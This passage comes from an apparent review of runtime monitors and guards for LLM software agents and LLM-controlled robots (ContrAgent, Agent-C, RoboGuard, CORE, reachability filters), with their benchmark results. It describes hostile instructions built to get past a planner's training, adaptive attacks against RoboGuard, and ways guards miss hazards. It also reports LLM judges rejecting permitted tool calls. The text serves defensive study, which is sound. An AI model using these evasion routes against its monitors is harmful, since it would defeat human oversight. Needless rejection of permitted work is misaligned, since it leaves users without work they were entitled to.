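| Classifier that detects injected text | 7.95% | 41.9% |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% |

Removing unneeded tools stopped more attacks than ContrAgent did and had the same completion rate, but it takes about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent. A version of ContrAgent with rules learned from the attacks reduced the attack success rate to 0.79%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks. Even the 11.1% attack success rate may be hard to match in use, because the monitor took each task's legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solution, which a deployed monitor would not have.

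Progent and VeriGuard, two other systems from 2025, are close rivals. Progent controls an agent's privileges, with a language model updating the policy as the agent works. VeriGuard uses a language model to write the policy as code, then formally verifies the code before use. Neither the Agent-C study nor the ContrAgent study tests these systems on its tasks, so there is no direct comparison. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues also compile policy documents into code that checks each tool call, and they demonstrate it on τ-bench's airline tasks. Language models may write inaccurate rules, a separate problem that affects all of these systems.

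### Delay, lost tasks and who ran the test

The retail figures are for Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks, which count as completed only if the agent finishes them without breaking the rules.

| Monitor and test | Tested by | Conformance or safety, without → with | Completion, without → with | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household tasks | Its developers | Hazards from up to 78.57% to 0% | 58.62% → 54.26% | About 1 ms per check |
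| AgentSpec, retail | Agent-C's developers | 37.69% → 84.06% | 25.52% → 37.39% | 71 s per task |
| Agent-C, retail | Its developers | 37.69% → 100% | 25.52% → 53.31% | 171 s per task |
| DynaGuard, retail | Agent-C's developers | 37.69% → 77.10% | 25.52% → 9.57% | 173 s per task |
| ContrAgent, SOPBench | Its developers | 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% | 0.135 s per task |
| Language model judging each call, SOPBench | ContrAgent's developers | 32% → 98% | 91% → 24% | 1.34 s per task |

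AgentSpec appears to take a millisecond in one row and over a minute in another because Wang and colleagues timed only the check, while Agent-C's developers timed whole tasks. A task takes longer when the agent has to write new calls after each refusal, or when it finishes a job it would otherwise have abandoned. The Agent-C paper doesn't separate these delays from the solver's running time, which it limits to two minutes. Delay also depends on how a rule is enforced, since a rule that requires the user's approval has to wait for the user to respond.

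Monitors that rely on a language model's judgement reduced task completion the most in both studies, because they rejected too many permitted calls. DynaGuard also didn't reliably make agents safer. In the adversarial retail tasks, Qwen3-32B caused harm in 19.61% of runs with DynaGuard and 13.73% without any monitor. Competitors ran both tests and may not have tuned these judges well, but the two teams found the same excess of rejections with different judges and benchmarks.

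AgentSpec performed worse in a rival team's tests than in its developers' own, but the tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other. In one retail case, AgentSpec let an agent authenticate Sophia Hernandez and then request an order that belonged to Ethan Thomas. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* attributes this to the lack of a check on who owned the order, and argues more generally that earlier monitors can't express rules about the state behind the tools. But AgentSpec's predicates are Python functions that receive the trajectory, so a developer could presumably write one that looks up the owner. The gap in performance may therefore be due as much to the rules the rival team wrote as to AgentSpec's language.

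So far, only their developers have reported results for Agent-C and ContrAgent. Two of ContrAgent's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software the system builds on. In a fairer comparison, an outside team would write the rules for every monitor from the same English policy, and other people would judge the finished sessions against that policy without seeing the formal rules.

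## Robot tests that check a language model's plan against safety rules

A robot's plan is a list of steps such as "go to the kitchen", and whether that step is safe depends on what is in the kitchen. A monitor can check the plan against rules written in temporal logic before the robot moves, but it also needs a description of the scene, whereas a monitor for a software agent can often work from just the tool call and a database. Most of the failures that researchers have traced come from errors in the scene description or in the rules.

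### The Safety Chip

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023, published in 2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues gave robots prohibitions in English. A language model translates each prohibition, such as a ban on entering the kitchen before the bathroom, into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the formula. The Safety Chip joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result into an automaton. A language model agent chooses the robot's actions one at a time. If an action would make it impossible to satisfy the rules, the Safety Chip removes it and returns an explanation, and the agent chooses again.

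The researchers tested this in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 20 tasks such as putting salmon in the fridge. They applied between one and five rules to each task. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered four rooms. The other also covered objects, for example requiring the robot to close the fridge if it had opened it. They then gave Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, two tasks with up to ten rules each. All the agents in the table used GPT-4.

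| Agent | Room rules: completed / safe | Object rules: completed / safe | Spot robot: completed / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% / 38% | 94% / 30% | not tested |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% / 56% | 100% / 56% | 98% / 34% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76% / 84% | 88% / 94% | not tested |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

The perfect safety scores are uninformative because the researchers scored the runs with the same automaton that the Safety Chip enforced. The simulator also supplied the true position and state of every object, and the robot test assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. The completion rates are more informative. Enforcing checked formulas barely lowered them, whereas unchecked formulas made the agent less safe and less likely to finish.

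The prompted agent did much worse with more rules. On the robot, it was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none of the runs with more than five. GPT-4 is an old model, and some newer ones follow written rules far better, so the gap may now be smaller. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The prompted agent tried to finish the task and broke the rules, while the agent with the Safety Chip stopped.

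### How RoboGuard writes its own specifications

The Safety Chip requires a person to write a prohibition for each relevant place and object, which is impractical when a robot enters an unfamiliar building. Ravichandran and colleagues introduced RoboGuard in 2025, and a journal accepted their paper in February 2026. RoboGuard instead starts with a few general rules and uses a language model to work out what they mean in the current scene.

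Before deployment, a designer lists the robot's commands and writes the safety rules. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While working, the robot uses its camera and lidar to build a semantic graph, a map whose nodes are regions it can drive to and objects it can reach from those regions.

RoboGuard gives the rules, the robot's commands and the map to a language model separate from the planner. This model never receives the user's request, so an instruction that causes the planner to produce a harmful plan cannot directly influence it. For each rule, the model reasons step by step and writes linear temporal logic (LTL) constraints on the robot's commands. RoboGuard combines these constraints into one formula, φ_safe.

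The rest of RoboGuard is conventional software that converts φ_safe into an automaton and the proposed plan into a sequence of propositions, one for each step. It then runs the sequence through the automaton. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies φ_safe.

Suppose the robot has one command, goto, and the map has two regions. The only propositions are then goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). If the map marks region_2 as a construction area, the rule about hazardous areas should lead the second model to write

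φ_safe = G ¬goto(region_2)

The automaton for this formula needs two states, *safe* and *violated*. Suppose the planner proposes goto(region_1) followed by goto(region_2). The first step leaves the automaton in *safe* and the second moves it to *violated*, so RoboGuard rejects the plan. It would accept a plan with only the first step.

What the robot does next is less clear. Ravichandran and colleagues say that it follows the proposed plan as far as safety allows, which suggests that it still visits region_1. But their published algorithm returns either the whole plan or φ_safe, which is a constraint rather than a list of steps. The robot can satisfy φ_safe by visiting region_1 or by staying still. The planner can try again, but the algorithm does not keep the harmless part of a rejected plan.

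### Simulated tests and the Jackal robot

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on plans from SPINE, a planner based on GPT-4o, and used GPT-4o for the guard as well. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, and phrased each in ten ways. The maps came from a real laboratory, an office floor and an office park, with regions and objects added or removed at random. They ran the 70 requests in all three kinds of environment, for 210 trials per condition and over 1,500 in total.

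SPINE refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests by itself. The rate of unsafe plans for these requests was 1.3% without RoboGuard and 0.2% with it. RoboGuard made much more difference when the researchers used instructions designed to get past the planner's training. The most effective of these produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it.

When the attacker could see RoboGuard's decisions and adapt to them, 2.5% of attempts succeeded. With full access to the guard's specifications and the map, 5.2% did, or about 11 of 210 trials. The figure of "below 3%" in the paper's abstract doesn't cover this hardest condition, though 5.2% is still a very large improvement.

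The physical tests used a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot that built its map as it drove. RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, every one of which had succeeded in hostile form without it. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and the 35 requests are rewordings of the same seven behaviours. Ravichandran and colleagues say the result was better than in simulation because they could construct harder scenes there.

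RoboGuard didn't reduce the completion of harmless tasks, which stayed at 100% in simulation and on the robot. But these tasks, such as counting chairs or checking whether a door was closed, weren't close to breaking any safety rules. A request for a hammer to make a repair would be a harder test. The guard has to identify the hammer as a potential weapon, but it doesn't receive the request, so it has to treat this user the same as one who wants to hurt somebody.

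Each check took one query to the language model and about 4,330 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues consider a single query practical to run while the robot operates, but they report no running times. Devising an adaptive hostile instruction took 15 queries and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens, which they regard as an extra burden on attackers. However, an attacker needs only one instruction that works, while the guard has to check every plan.

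The system was much safer when the second model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas. In the office building, 4.3% of hostile instructions succeeded against the full system, compared with 12.8% when the second model wrote its formulas without reasoning first. Making the model's output more random had no effect on the full system, but raised the success rate to 25.7% without reasoning. In the examples shown, the version without reasoning both omitted constraints and wrote incorrect ones.

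The designer can also change the rules to suit the job. For a robot that has to look for people at a disaster, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. For a construction site, they dropped the rule against hazardous areas. Across the two settings, RoboGuard let through one unsafe plan and blocked none of the harmless tasks.

### What the theorem guarantees

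Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the control plan from RoboGuard's second stage satisfies the safety formula φ_safe, whatever plan the planner proposes. For a plan that passes, the proof is simple. Each step corresponds to one proposition and the plan is finite, so the automaton can read it to the end, and RoboGuard accepts it only if it satisfies the formula. For a replacement plan, the proof relies on an earlier method for planning with conflicting specifications. The theorem tacitly assumes that the constraints in φ_safe don't conflict with one another.

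The theorem means that manipulating the planner cannot get an unsafe plan past a correct formula, but it takes φ_safe as given. In the two-region example, suppose the mapping software misses the construction signs and labels region_2 "ground_2". The prompt tells the second model not to infer much from generic names like this, so it has no basis for forbidding the region. The plan to enter region_2 then passes, and the robot drives into the construction area. This is consistent with the theorem because the plan satisfies φ_safe. If the software instead attaches the construction label to the wrong region, RoboGuard forbids the safe region and permits the dangerous one.

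Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on the specification φ_safe matching the designer's understanding of what is safe. They attribute the simulated failures to specifications that the second model missed or got wrong, usually because the rule involved timing or an object's less obvious uses. They also name three limitations. RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. The second model will have to reason over larger maps and more rules as robots take on harder environments. LTL may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety.

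*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar dependence in LIMP, a planner that translates the user's instruction into temporal logic and plans from the translation. LIMP's plans are correct as long as the translation is right, its terms are matched to the right things in the scene, and the model of what the robot's actions do is accurate.

### Hazards missing from the specification

An outside test suggests that RoboGuard's three rules leave many unsafe commands uncovered. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) compared RoboGuard with their own system, SafeGate, on 230 robot commands. RoboGuard authorised 39% of the unsafe commands and 74.7% of the safe ones, while SafeGate authorised none of the unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. RoboGuard also authorised 28 of 30 additional simulated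 tasks that a robot should have refused or asked about.

Those 30 tasks included hazards that arise from missing information or appear only after the robot has finished. The command "Bring the bottle to the person" breaks no rule, but the robot may not know what is in the bottle or who the person is. SafeGate can ask a question about such a command, whereas RoboGuard can only accept or reject a plan.

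The test was not neutral, because Obi and colleagues built both SafeGate and the benchmark, and wrote the first version of the hazard templates that SafeGate relies on. They also applied RoboGuard's constraints to commands, although RoboGuard was designed to check plans. The 39% is therefore poor evidence of how often RoboGuard would fail on a robot. It does show that a near-perfect result on seven behaviours, with rules chosen to cover them, does not reliably predict how well a system handles other hazards. SafeGate has a similar weakness, since its first step also uses a language model to list the hazards, and a command can pass if the model misses its hazard.

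*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a language model writes the specification in one pass and nobody checks it, the specification can be incomplete or wrong for long instructions that mix safe and unsafe requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for several household jobs, one of which leaves an oven on with its door open, and RoboGuard accepts that job.

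RuleGraph discards the unsafe jobs and plans only the others. It writes a plan for each relevant rule, then merges the plans step by step until one satisfies every rule. This addresses RoboGuard's tendency to reject a whole plan because of one bad step. On 97 long instructions, none of the attacks succeeded and the robot completed 83.51% of the legitimate tasks. But RuleGraph uses a language model instead of an automaton to judge whether a plan follows the rules, so it lacks the guarantee that RoboGuard's theorem provides.

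### Routes the plan doesn't mention

RoboGuard can also approve a dangerous plan when both the map and the rule are correct. Suppose a construction area lies between the robot and a hall. The plan is goto(hall) and the specification is G ¬goto(construction_area). The plan passes because it doesn't include goto(construction_area), but the navigation software then takes the shortest route, which runs through the construction area.

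Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, tested this with SPINE and the unmodified RoboGuard verifier on 14 cases. In five, the verifier returned an error because of how the actions were written. In the other nine, it accepted five safe plans, blocked two unsafe ones and accepted two whose routes crossed the construction area. The researchers designed the maps to contain such routes, ran each case once and used no physical robot, so the results show that the fault exists but not how common it is.

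The same gap between commands and positions affects rules about waiting. To stop the robot from blocking a region *a*, RoboGuard's prompt suggests a formula of the form

G (goto(a) → F ¬goto(a))

Suppose *a* is an emergency exit, and the plan is to drive there and then inspect the exit sign. The second step satisfies a literal reading of the formula because it isn't a goto(a) command, but the robot is still standing in front of the exit. Using propositions about the robot's location instead of the commands it receives would avoid this.

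GARV lists every region that each command might take the robot through and checks all the possible routes. If the navigation software can be made to follow a particular route, GARV also looks for a safe one. It found a safe alternative in 72 of 90 simulated evaluations where the shortest route crossed a forbidden region, and the other 18 had no safe route within the permitted length. Deleting the forbidden region from the map gave the same result every time, so developers whose rules only ban fixed areas may not need the full search. More complicated rules, such as avoiding an area until the robot has passed a checkpoint, require it. Das and colleagues also make their guarantee conditional on the map.

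None of these checks can correct a robot that strays from an approved route, because they act on a proposal before it runs. The controller below the planner has to make that correction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of agents in the physical world, places RoboGuard and SafeGate among these pre-execution checks.

### Maps that are incomplete or wrong

A robot in a new building starts with an almost empty map. In one Jackal trial, the planner was asked to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a specification that kept the robot away from them. This worked because the robot detected the person in time; if the detector had missed them, RoboGuard could not have written that specification.

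*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system from RoboGuard's lead authors that needs no map beforehand. CORE uses a model that reads images to infer safety rules from the robot's camera. If the camera shows a wet floor sign, for example, the model marks the area around the sign as unsafe. CORE then finds that area in the image, projects it onto a grid of the floor and uses a control barrier function to keep the robot out.

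CORE, which infers safety rules from images, was tested in 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the robot's goal would have led it somewhere unsafe. CORE prevented 93.3% of the unsafe runs. In these scenes, that was almost as good as a version given the correct rules in advance, which prevented 96.6%. A version whose language model had to write the rules before deployment, without seeing the place, prevented 16.6%, and ordinary obstacle avoidance prevented none.

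CORE's guarantee is probabilistic because its perception can fail. The calculated chance of completing a journey without entering an unsafe area is 90%. This figure depends on how often the image model detects a hazard, which Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues estimated from its performance on 100 images of their own test environments. The robot must also recognise the danger before reaching it. The model takes about four seconds to process an image, and in some simulated failures the correct rule came too late.

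CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 laboratory trials on a Spot robot. In one of the four failures, the model wrote an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe path. In the other three, the system misidentified an object or put the constraint in the wrong place. The barrier function enforced every constraint it received.

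## Robot tests of layered control, with a conventional controller below the language model

A plan check can approve the step "go to bed 4", but it can't stop the robot from hitting a chair on the way. In robots that use language models, collision avoidance is usually handled by a conventional controller, which runs many times a second and works with distances and speeds instead of words. In tests, these controllers have enforced rules about distance and speed well when the sensors found the right objects. However, they can't detect whether the language model has chosen the right task.

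### One instruction, three time scales

Suppose a nurse tells a delivery robot to take the patient in bed 4 her evening medicine and to be quiet there. The language model picks the first subgoal, collecting the tray for bed 4. A planner or a library of skills then checks whether the robot can do this now. The robot needs a free gripper and a tray within reach, so the planner may first send it to the pharmacy. A route planner finds a path, and a fast controller follows it while enforcing limits, such as a minimum distance from people or a low speed near the bed. On a robot with an arm, the controller can also limit force.

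The layers work at very different speeds. According to Du and Chan, the language model makes decisions seconds to minutes apart. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a wheeled robot whose lower layers run at the rates below.

| Layer | Decision | How often | Distance travelled in between at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Collect the tray for bed 4 | For example, every 5 seconds | 2.5 m |
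| Route planner | Pass to the left of the desk | Twice a second | 25 cm |
| Controller and safety filter | Slow the wheels now | 20 times a second | 2.5 cm |

SayCan, from 2022, is an early example of this hierarchy. According to Du and Chan, it uses a learned value function to filter the language model's plan, so that the robot starts only skills that are feasible in its surroundings. The filter checks feasibility rather than safety, so it could allow a robot that is good at pouring to pour bleach. Later in 2022, Inner Monologue returned feedback from the environment to the language model. In 2023, LLM+P used the model to translate the task into a formal problem and a classical program to do the planning.

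### Planning with rigid preconditions

*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that alternates between a classical planner and a language model. An engineer first writes down each action's effects and its preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before the robot can perform it. The language model translates the user's task into a goal, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it.

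If the search fails, or something goes wrong while the robot is acting, the language model proposes the next action. The search program checks that action's preconditions. If they don't hold, it looks for steps that would make them hold, and the robot performs those first. For example, if the model proposes putting an apple in a container but the robot hasn't picked up the apple, the program can add the missing steps.

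The researchers tested this on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks), on harder simulated tasks of their own, and on a Spot robot with an arm. Each figure is the share of tasks completed.

| Test | Model | Language model alone | With precondition checks | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | GPT-4o | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
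| Harder simulation, 16 tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Harder simulation, 16 tasks | GPT-4o | 31.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Spot robot, 10 tasks | GPT-4o | 50% | 70% | 100% |

In ALFWorld, the search program nearly always found a complete plan and supplied about four-fifths of the robot's actions. It found a complete plan less than 2% of the time for the harder tasks, such as "Cook an egg" when the robot had no action called "cook". The language model therefore did most of the planning on these tasks, and most of the improvement came from checking preconditions.

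The full system was also more consistent. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in all ten runs of each of ten ALFWorld tasks, while the language model alone succeeded in 43% of runs. It also used about 1,700 tokens per run instead of 33,900. The method raised the small Llama 3B model's success rate by much less, from 3% to 32%.

The robot result is weaker evidence because each method attempted each task only once. A method that succeeded ten times out of ten could still have a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The version with only precondition checks also failed three tasks that the language model had completed alone, so chance may have influenced the ranking. Still, some differences have a clear explanation. The search program completed only three tasks by itself, and one of its failures involved a person who would hand over a bag only in return for a drink, a condition nobody could have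 written into the plan beforehand.

Byrd and colleagues measured completed tasks, not safety violations. Most preconditions describe what is physically possible. An engineer could also add safety rules as preconditions, but the system treats an unmet precondition as a goal. If the medicine cabinet must be unlocked before the robot opens it, and the robot can unlock it, the search program will have the robot do so. A safety rule therefore needs a condition that no robot action can bring about, such as a pharmacist's approval.

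### Turning English rules into limits on movement

Feng and colleagues also start with rules in English, but enforce them on every movement. GPT-4o translates each rule into a form with fields for the rule type, the object, the distance to keep, and the maximum driving and turning speeds. It also has to make vague rules concrete. For example, "be extra careful near stairs" becomes a requirement that the robot be either far enough from the stairs or slow enough.

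Image software then finds the named object and marks its position on a map. Before each command takes effect, the safety filter simulates possible movements. If the command would leave too little margin, the robot instead takes the safest movement the filter has found. The filter takes about 2 milliseconds, while a smoother version that looks for the safe command closest to the original takes about 10.

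The researchers tested each of 22 rules or rule combinations five times in simulation. They compared the system with a filter that only prevented collisions and didn't use the English rules.

| Type of rule | Example | Runs | Rule kept | Rule kept with collision filter only | Full system ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-go area | Avoid the swimming pool | 20 | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| Spatial relation | Don't go beneath the table | 25 | 100% | 80% | 8% |
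| Distance | Stay 0.25 m from cars | 10 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Speed | Move slowly on the carpet | 30 | 93% | 17% | 3% |
| Combination | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 15 | 93% | 33% | 20% |
| Vague instruction | Be extra careful near stairs | 10 | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The full system followed the rule in about 107 of 110 runs. It ran out of time when the image software made a forbidden area too large, or when the filter kept overriding the controller even though a safe path existed. In a separate test of the translation step, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

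These are good results under easy conditions. The simulator supplied perfect positions and noise-free images, and nothing in the scene moved except the robot. The route planner also avoided the forbidden areas, so the figures measure the route planner and the filter together.

Feng and colleagues also tried one rule, "Don't go under the standing desk", on a TurtleBot in a cluttered office. The robot's lidar map didn't mark the space under the desk as an obstacle, so with only the collision filter, the robot tried to take a shortcut under the desk. With the rule, it went around the desk and reached its goal.

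The filter doesn't formally guarantee that a safe command will always leave the robot another safe one to follow it. It looks only a short way ahead and tries a limited sample of movements, so it can miss a safe one. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice because the robot can brake. The simulated robot can stop from its top speed of 1.5 metres per second in half a second. This argument wouldn't apply to a robot arm holding a full glass, because a sudden stop could spill it.

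### Computing where a robot or car could go

Reachability filters can give stronger guarantees. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short sequence of movement commands. A program then computes the reachable set, which contains every position the robot could be in at each step if it follows those commands. The plan passes only if no position in the set overlaps an obstacle.

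The program uses recorded trips to estimate how the robot moves, so it doesn't need equations for the robot's motion. It then enlarges the set of positions the robot could reach to allow for noise, errors in the estimate and gaps between recordings. These allowances add up with each step. If each step adds 5 cm of uncertainty, a plan that should end 30 cm from a wall passes with five steps (25 cm of uncertainty) but fails with seven (35 cm).

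When a plan fails, the program tries to adjust its commands. If it can't within one time step, the robot returns to its previous safe plan, which ends with the robot braking to a stop. The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them at once, and that it can always brake and stay still. It also requires an upper limit on how sharply the robot's response can change between similar situations. Hafez and colleagues estimate this limit from the recordings and assume they have enough. If no recorded trip includes wet floor, the estimate could be too low there.

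*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies reachability to driving. The language model receives a description of the road, the car and the surrounding traffic. It returns a ranked list of action pairs, each with one action for speed and one for lane, such as stopping while staying in the current lane. The system translates each pair into temporal logic and combines it with formal traffic rules. It then computes the positions and speeds the car could reach while following the pair, obeying the rules and avoiding other traffic.

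If this set becomes empty at any point in the planning period, the car can't carry out the action safely, and the system tries the next pair on the list. The car can carry out the first pair that passes, or a conventional trajectory planner can limit its search to the reachable set. If every pair fails or the language model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

Lin and colleagues use a slightly larger set than the exact one, which is generally infeasible to compute. If the larger set is empty, the exact set must be empty too, but a non-empty larger set doesn't guarantee that the exact set is non-empty. An action can therefore pass even if no safe trajectory exists for it, so the guarantee also depends on the trajectory planner and the fail-safe plan.

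The guarantee also depends on predictions of what other drivers will do. Lin and colleagues tested the system in simulation, using the most likely movements of other traffic in some tests and sets of possible movements in others. They report that it found provably safe actions even in dense traffic, and actions that complied with traffic law where possible. The tests that used sets of possible movements are more relevant to safety, because other drivers don't always do the most likely thing.

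### When a guarantee at one layer survives at the next

A lower layer's guarantee can hold despite any mistake by the language model, provided that its proof covers every command the upper layers can send and that those layers cannot change the proof's assumptions. A sound collision filter meets the first condition because it checks every command.

Systems that let a language model write the safety rules may fail the second condition. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a slow loop uses a language model to write the safe set for a car that has to stay in its lane, and to provide starting estimates for unknown quantities such as the road's grip. A fast loop then restricts the car's controls so that the expected probability of staying in the safe set over a chosen period remains above a threshold, such as 99%.

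Wang, Deng and colleagues prove that the probability stays above the threshold if it starts there and the controls always obey the restriction. However, the fast loop calculates the probability from the safe set and the current estimates. If the language model draws the lane too wide or assumes an icy road is dry, the calculated probability can remain at 99% while the car is in danger. The system updates its estimates from driving data, which may correct the mistake about the road, but not necessarily soon enough.

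Changing a rule while the robot moves can also break a guarantee. Suppose a robot is passing a bed at 1 metre per second when a nurse limits its speed there to 0.3 metres per second. The robot is now outside the safe set, although every earlier command was safe. The system has to give the robot time to slow down before the new limit applies, or accept a brief violation.

Guarantees about a plan are harder to preserve than guarantees about movement, because every layer below the planner has to carry out the plan as the planner assumed. The navigation software failed to do this when it drove through a construction area on the way to an approved destination. A safety filter could also fail to do this if it steered the robot around a patient and through a ward the robot was not yet allowed to enter. A filter can also keep the robot safe by holding it still, but then a guarantee that the medicine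 will eventually arrive no longer holds.

The delivery robot can fail even when every guarantee holds. Suppose the language model confuses two patients and chooses the tray for bed 5 instead of bed 4. The tray is within reach and the gripper is free, so the planner allows the pickup. The robot keeps its distance from people, slows down near bed 4 and hands over the wrong medicine. Better collision avoidance wouldn't help, because the lower layers never receive the information that would reveal the mistake.

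Designers have to add a check at the layer that has that information. The robot could scan the tray and the patient's wristband, and the planner could require a match before it allows the handover. A program should compare the two codes instead of the language model, which could repeat its original mistake. The lower layers must then ensure that the robot hands over the same tray it scanned.

Engineers can combine the error rates of such layers without assuming that their failures are independent. If the chance of an error is at most 1% in scanning, 2% in handling the tray and 3% in navigation, the chance that all three succeed is at least

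1 − (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.94

This guarantee applies to the delivery only if the three categories cover every way it can go wrong. If a pharmacist puts the wrong pills in a correctly labelled tray, all three can succeed and the patient will still get the wrong medicine.

### Delays and changes of mode

Even if each controller works well, a slow language model that keeps changing its settings can make the whole system unstable, so that errors grow instead of shrinking. Du and Chan treat this as a version of an older problem, controlling a machine over an unreliable network. The language model's settings arrive late, like a delayed sensor reading. If a call takes five seconds and the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, the robot is 2.5 metres past the position the settings were based on when they arrive. Engineers have tools for bounding the effects of such delays.

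They also ask what happens when the language model switches the controller from one mode to another, which they say researchers have largely left unanalysed. Two modes that each work well can fail when they alternate. Suppose a robot has a position error p and a heading error q, and each step changes them as follows:

Mode A: (p, q) → (2q, 0)

Mode B: (p, q) → (0, 2p)

Either mode removes both errors within two steps if the robot stays in it. But if the robot starts with errors of (0, 1) and alternates between the modes, beginning with A, the errors become (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keep doubling. Requiring the robot to stay in each mode for at least two steps prevents this. If a language model reconsiders its choice at irregular intervals, the software that applies its settings needs a similar limit.

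In groups of robots, the language model may also change which robots communicate and what role each one has. A wrong decision by one robot can then spread to the others before anyone detects it. Du and Chan note that existing benchmarks don't measure whether a system stays stable when the language model makes errors. High completion rates, such as those from the tests on Spot, are therefore weak evidence of stability.

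### Models that output motor commands directly

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output the robot's movements. RT-2, from 2023, represents movements as tokens, so it can produce them the way it produces words. OpenVLA followed in 2024, and other models generate movements by diffusion, the method behind many image generators. These models don't have to produce an explicit subgoal or list of steps, so a planner may have no proposed action whose preconditions it can check. A monitor that enforces an order of steps would have to infer from the movements which step the robot is performing.

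Du and Chan argue that guarantees get weaker as the language model gets closer to the motors. They rate a system that writes industrial control programs highest, because engineers can verify each program before using it. SayCan comes next, with checks during operation, and RT-2 has essentially no formal guarantee.

Engineers can build safer systems around these models than that ranking suggests, though it is accurate for the models themselves. A filter on motor commands can guarantee collision avoidance for RT-2 just as it can for a conventional planner. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that applies barrier-function filters to the outputs of vision-language-action models to prevent collisions and to enforce rules that depend on what the objects are. Checks on the order of steps and the choice of task, such as which tray to deliver, are harder to replace.

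These filters can also make the model worse at its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that a filter's corrections can move the robot away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations. For example, if the arm reaches for a cup from the left in every demonstration and the filter lifts it over a bottle instead, the model may be unable to continue from the new position. The paper proposes training on more varied demonstrations so that the model can recover after a correction. This training is meant to help the robot finish its task, since the filter can keep the arm from hitting the bottle whether or not the model recovers.

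Developers could also put vision-language-action models underneath a planner. Byrd and colleagues designed their planner to work regardless of how the robot performs each action, and expect engineers to replace the current skills with better ones. One of these models could carry out "pick up the tray" after the planner has chosen and checked a tray. But the planner would proceed as if the model had picked up the chosen tray, so the robot would need to scan the tray again after grasping it.

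Du and Chan think a language model could move from the slow supervisory role into the fast loop if it is fast enough, a certified filter retains control over safety, and someone establishes a bound on the model's errors. Conventional filters can already meet the second requirement for some physical limits. The third remains unsolved in general, partly because a model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

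## Simulation tests of learned filters that predict harm and recover

Developers can't compute a safety filter exactly without equations for how websites or people behave, so some researchers train one on simulated or recorded outcomes. These learned filters have prevented many failures in tests, but most of the tests are small, and no filter has a proof that covers real use.

### When refusing causes harm

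Most guardrails for language models classify a request or an answer and block it if it looks dangerous. Pandya and colleagues object that these guardrails do not address what happens after the block. If an agent is steering a car toward an obstacle and the guardrail blocks the agent's next command, the car keeps moving and hits the obstacle. They also object that the classifiers learn from labelled text or from the result of a single step, while the harm may come many steps later.

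The argument applies wherever the world keeps changing while the agent does nothing. It is weaker for a coding agent, which can usually wait. Recovery also has a drawback that refusal lacks, because the fallback takes an action nobody asked for. For example, a fallback that removes items from a shopping cart determines which items the customer goes without.

### How the filter scores an action

The filter uses the margin ℓ and the safety value V from the purchasing example. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and the value is the smallest margin the car will have if the agent steers as well as possible. The worst margin from now on is either the next one or the worst one after that, whichever is smaller. The score Q of an action a is therefore

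Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), V(z′) }

where s′ is the next state, and z and z′ are the agent's summaries of what it has observed before and after the action. V(z) is the highest score of any available action. As before, an action with a positive score goes through, and otherwise the fallback policy takes the highest-scoring one.

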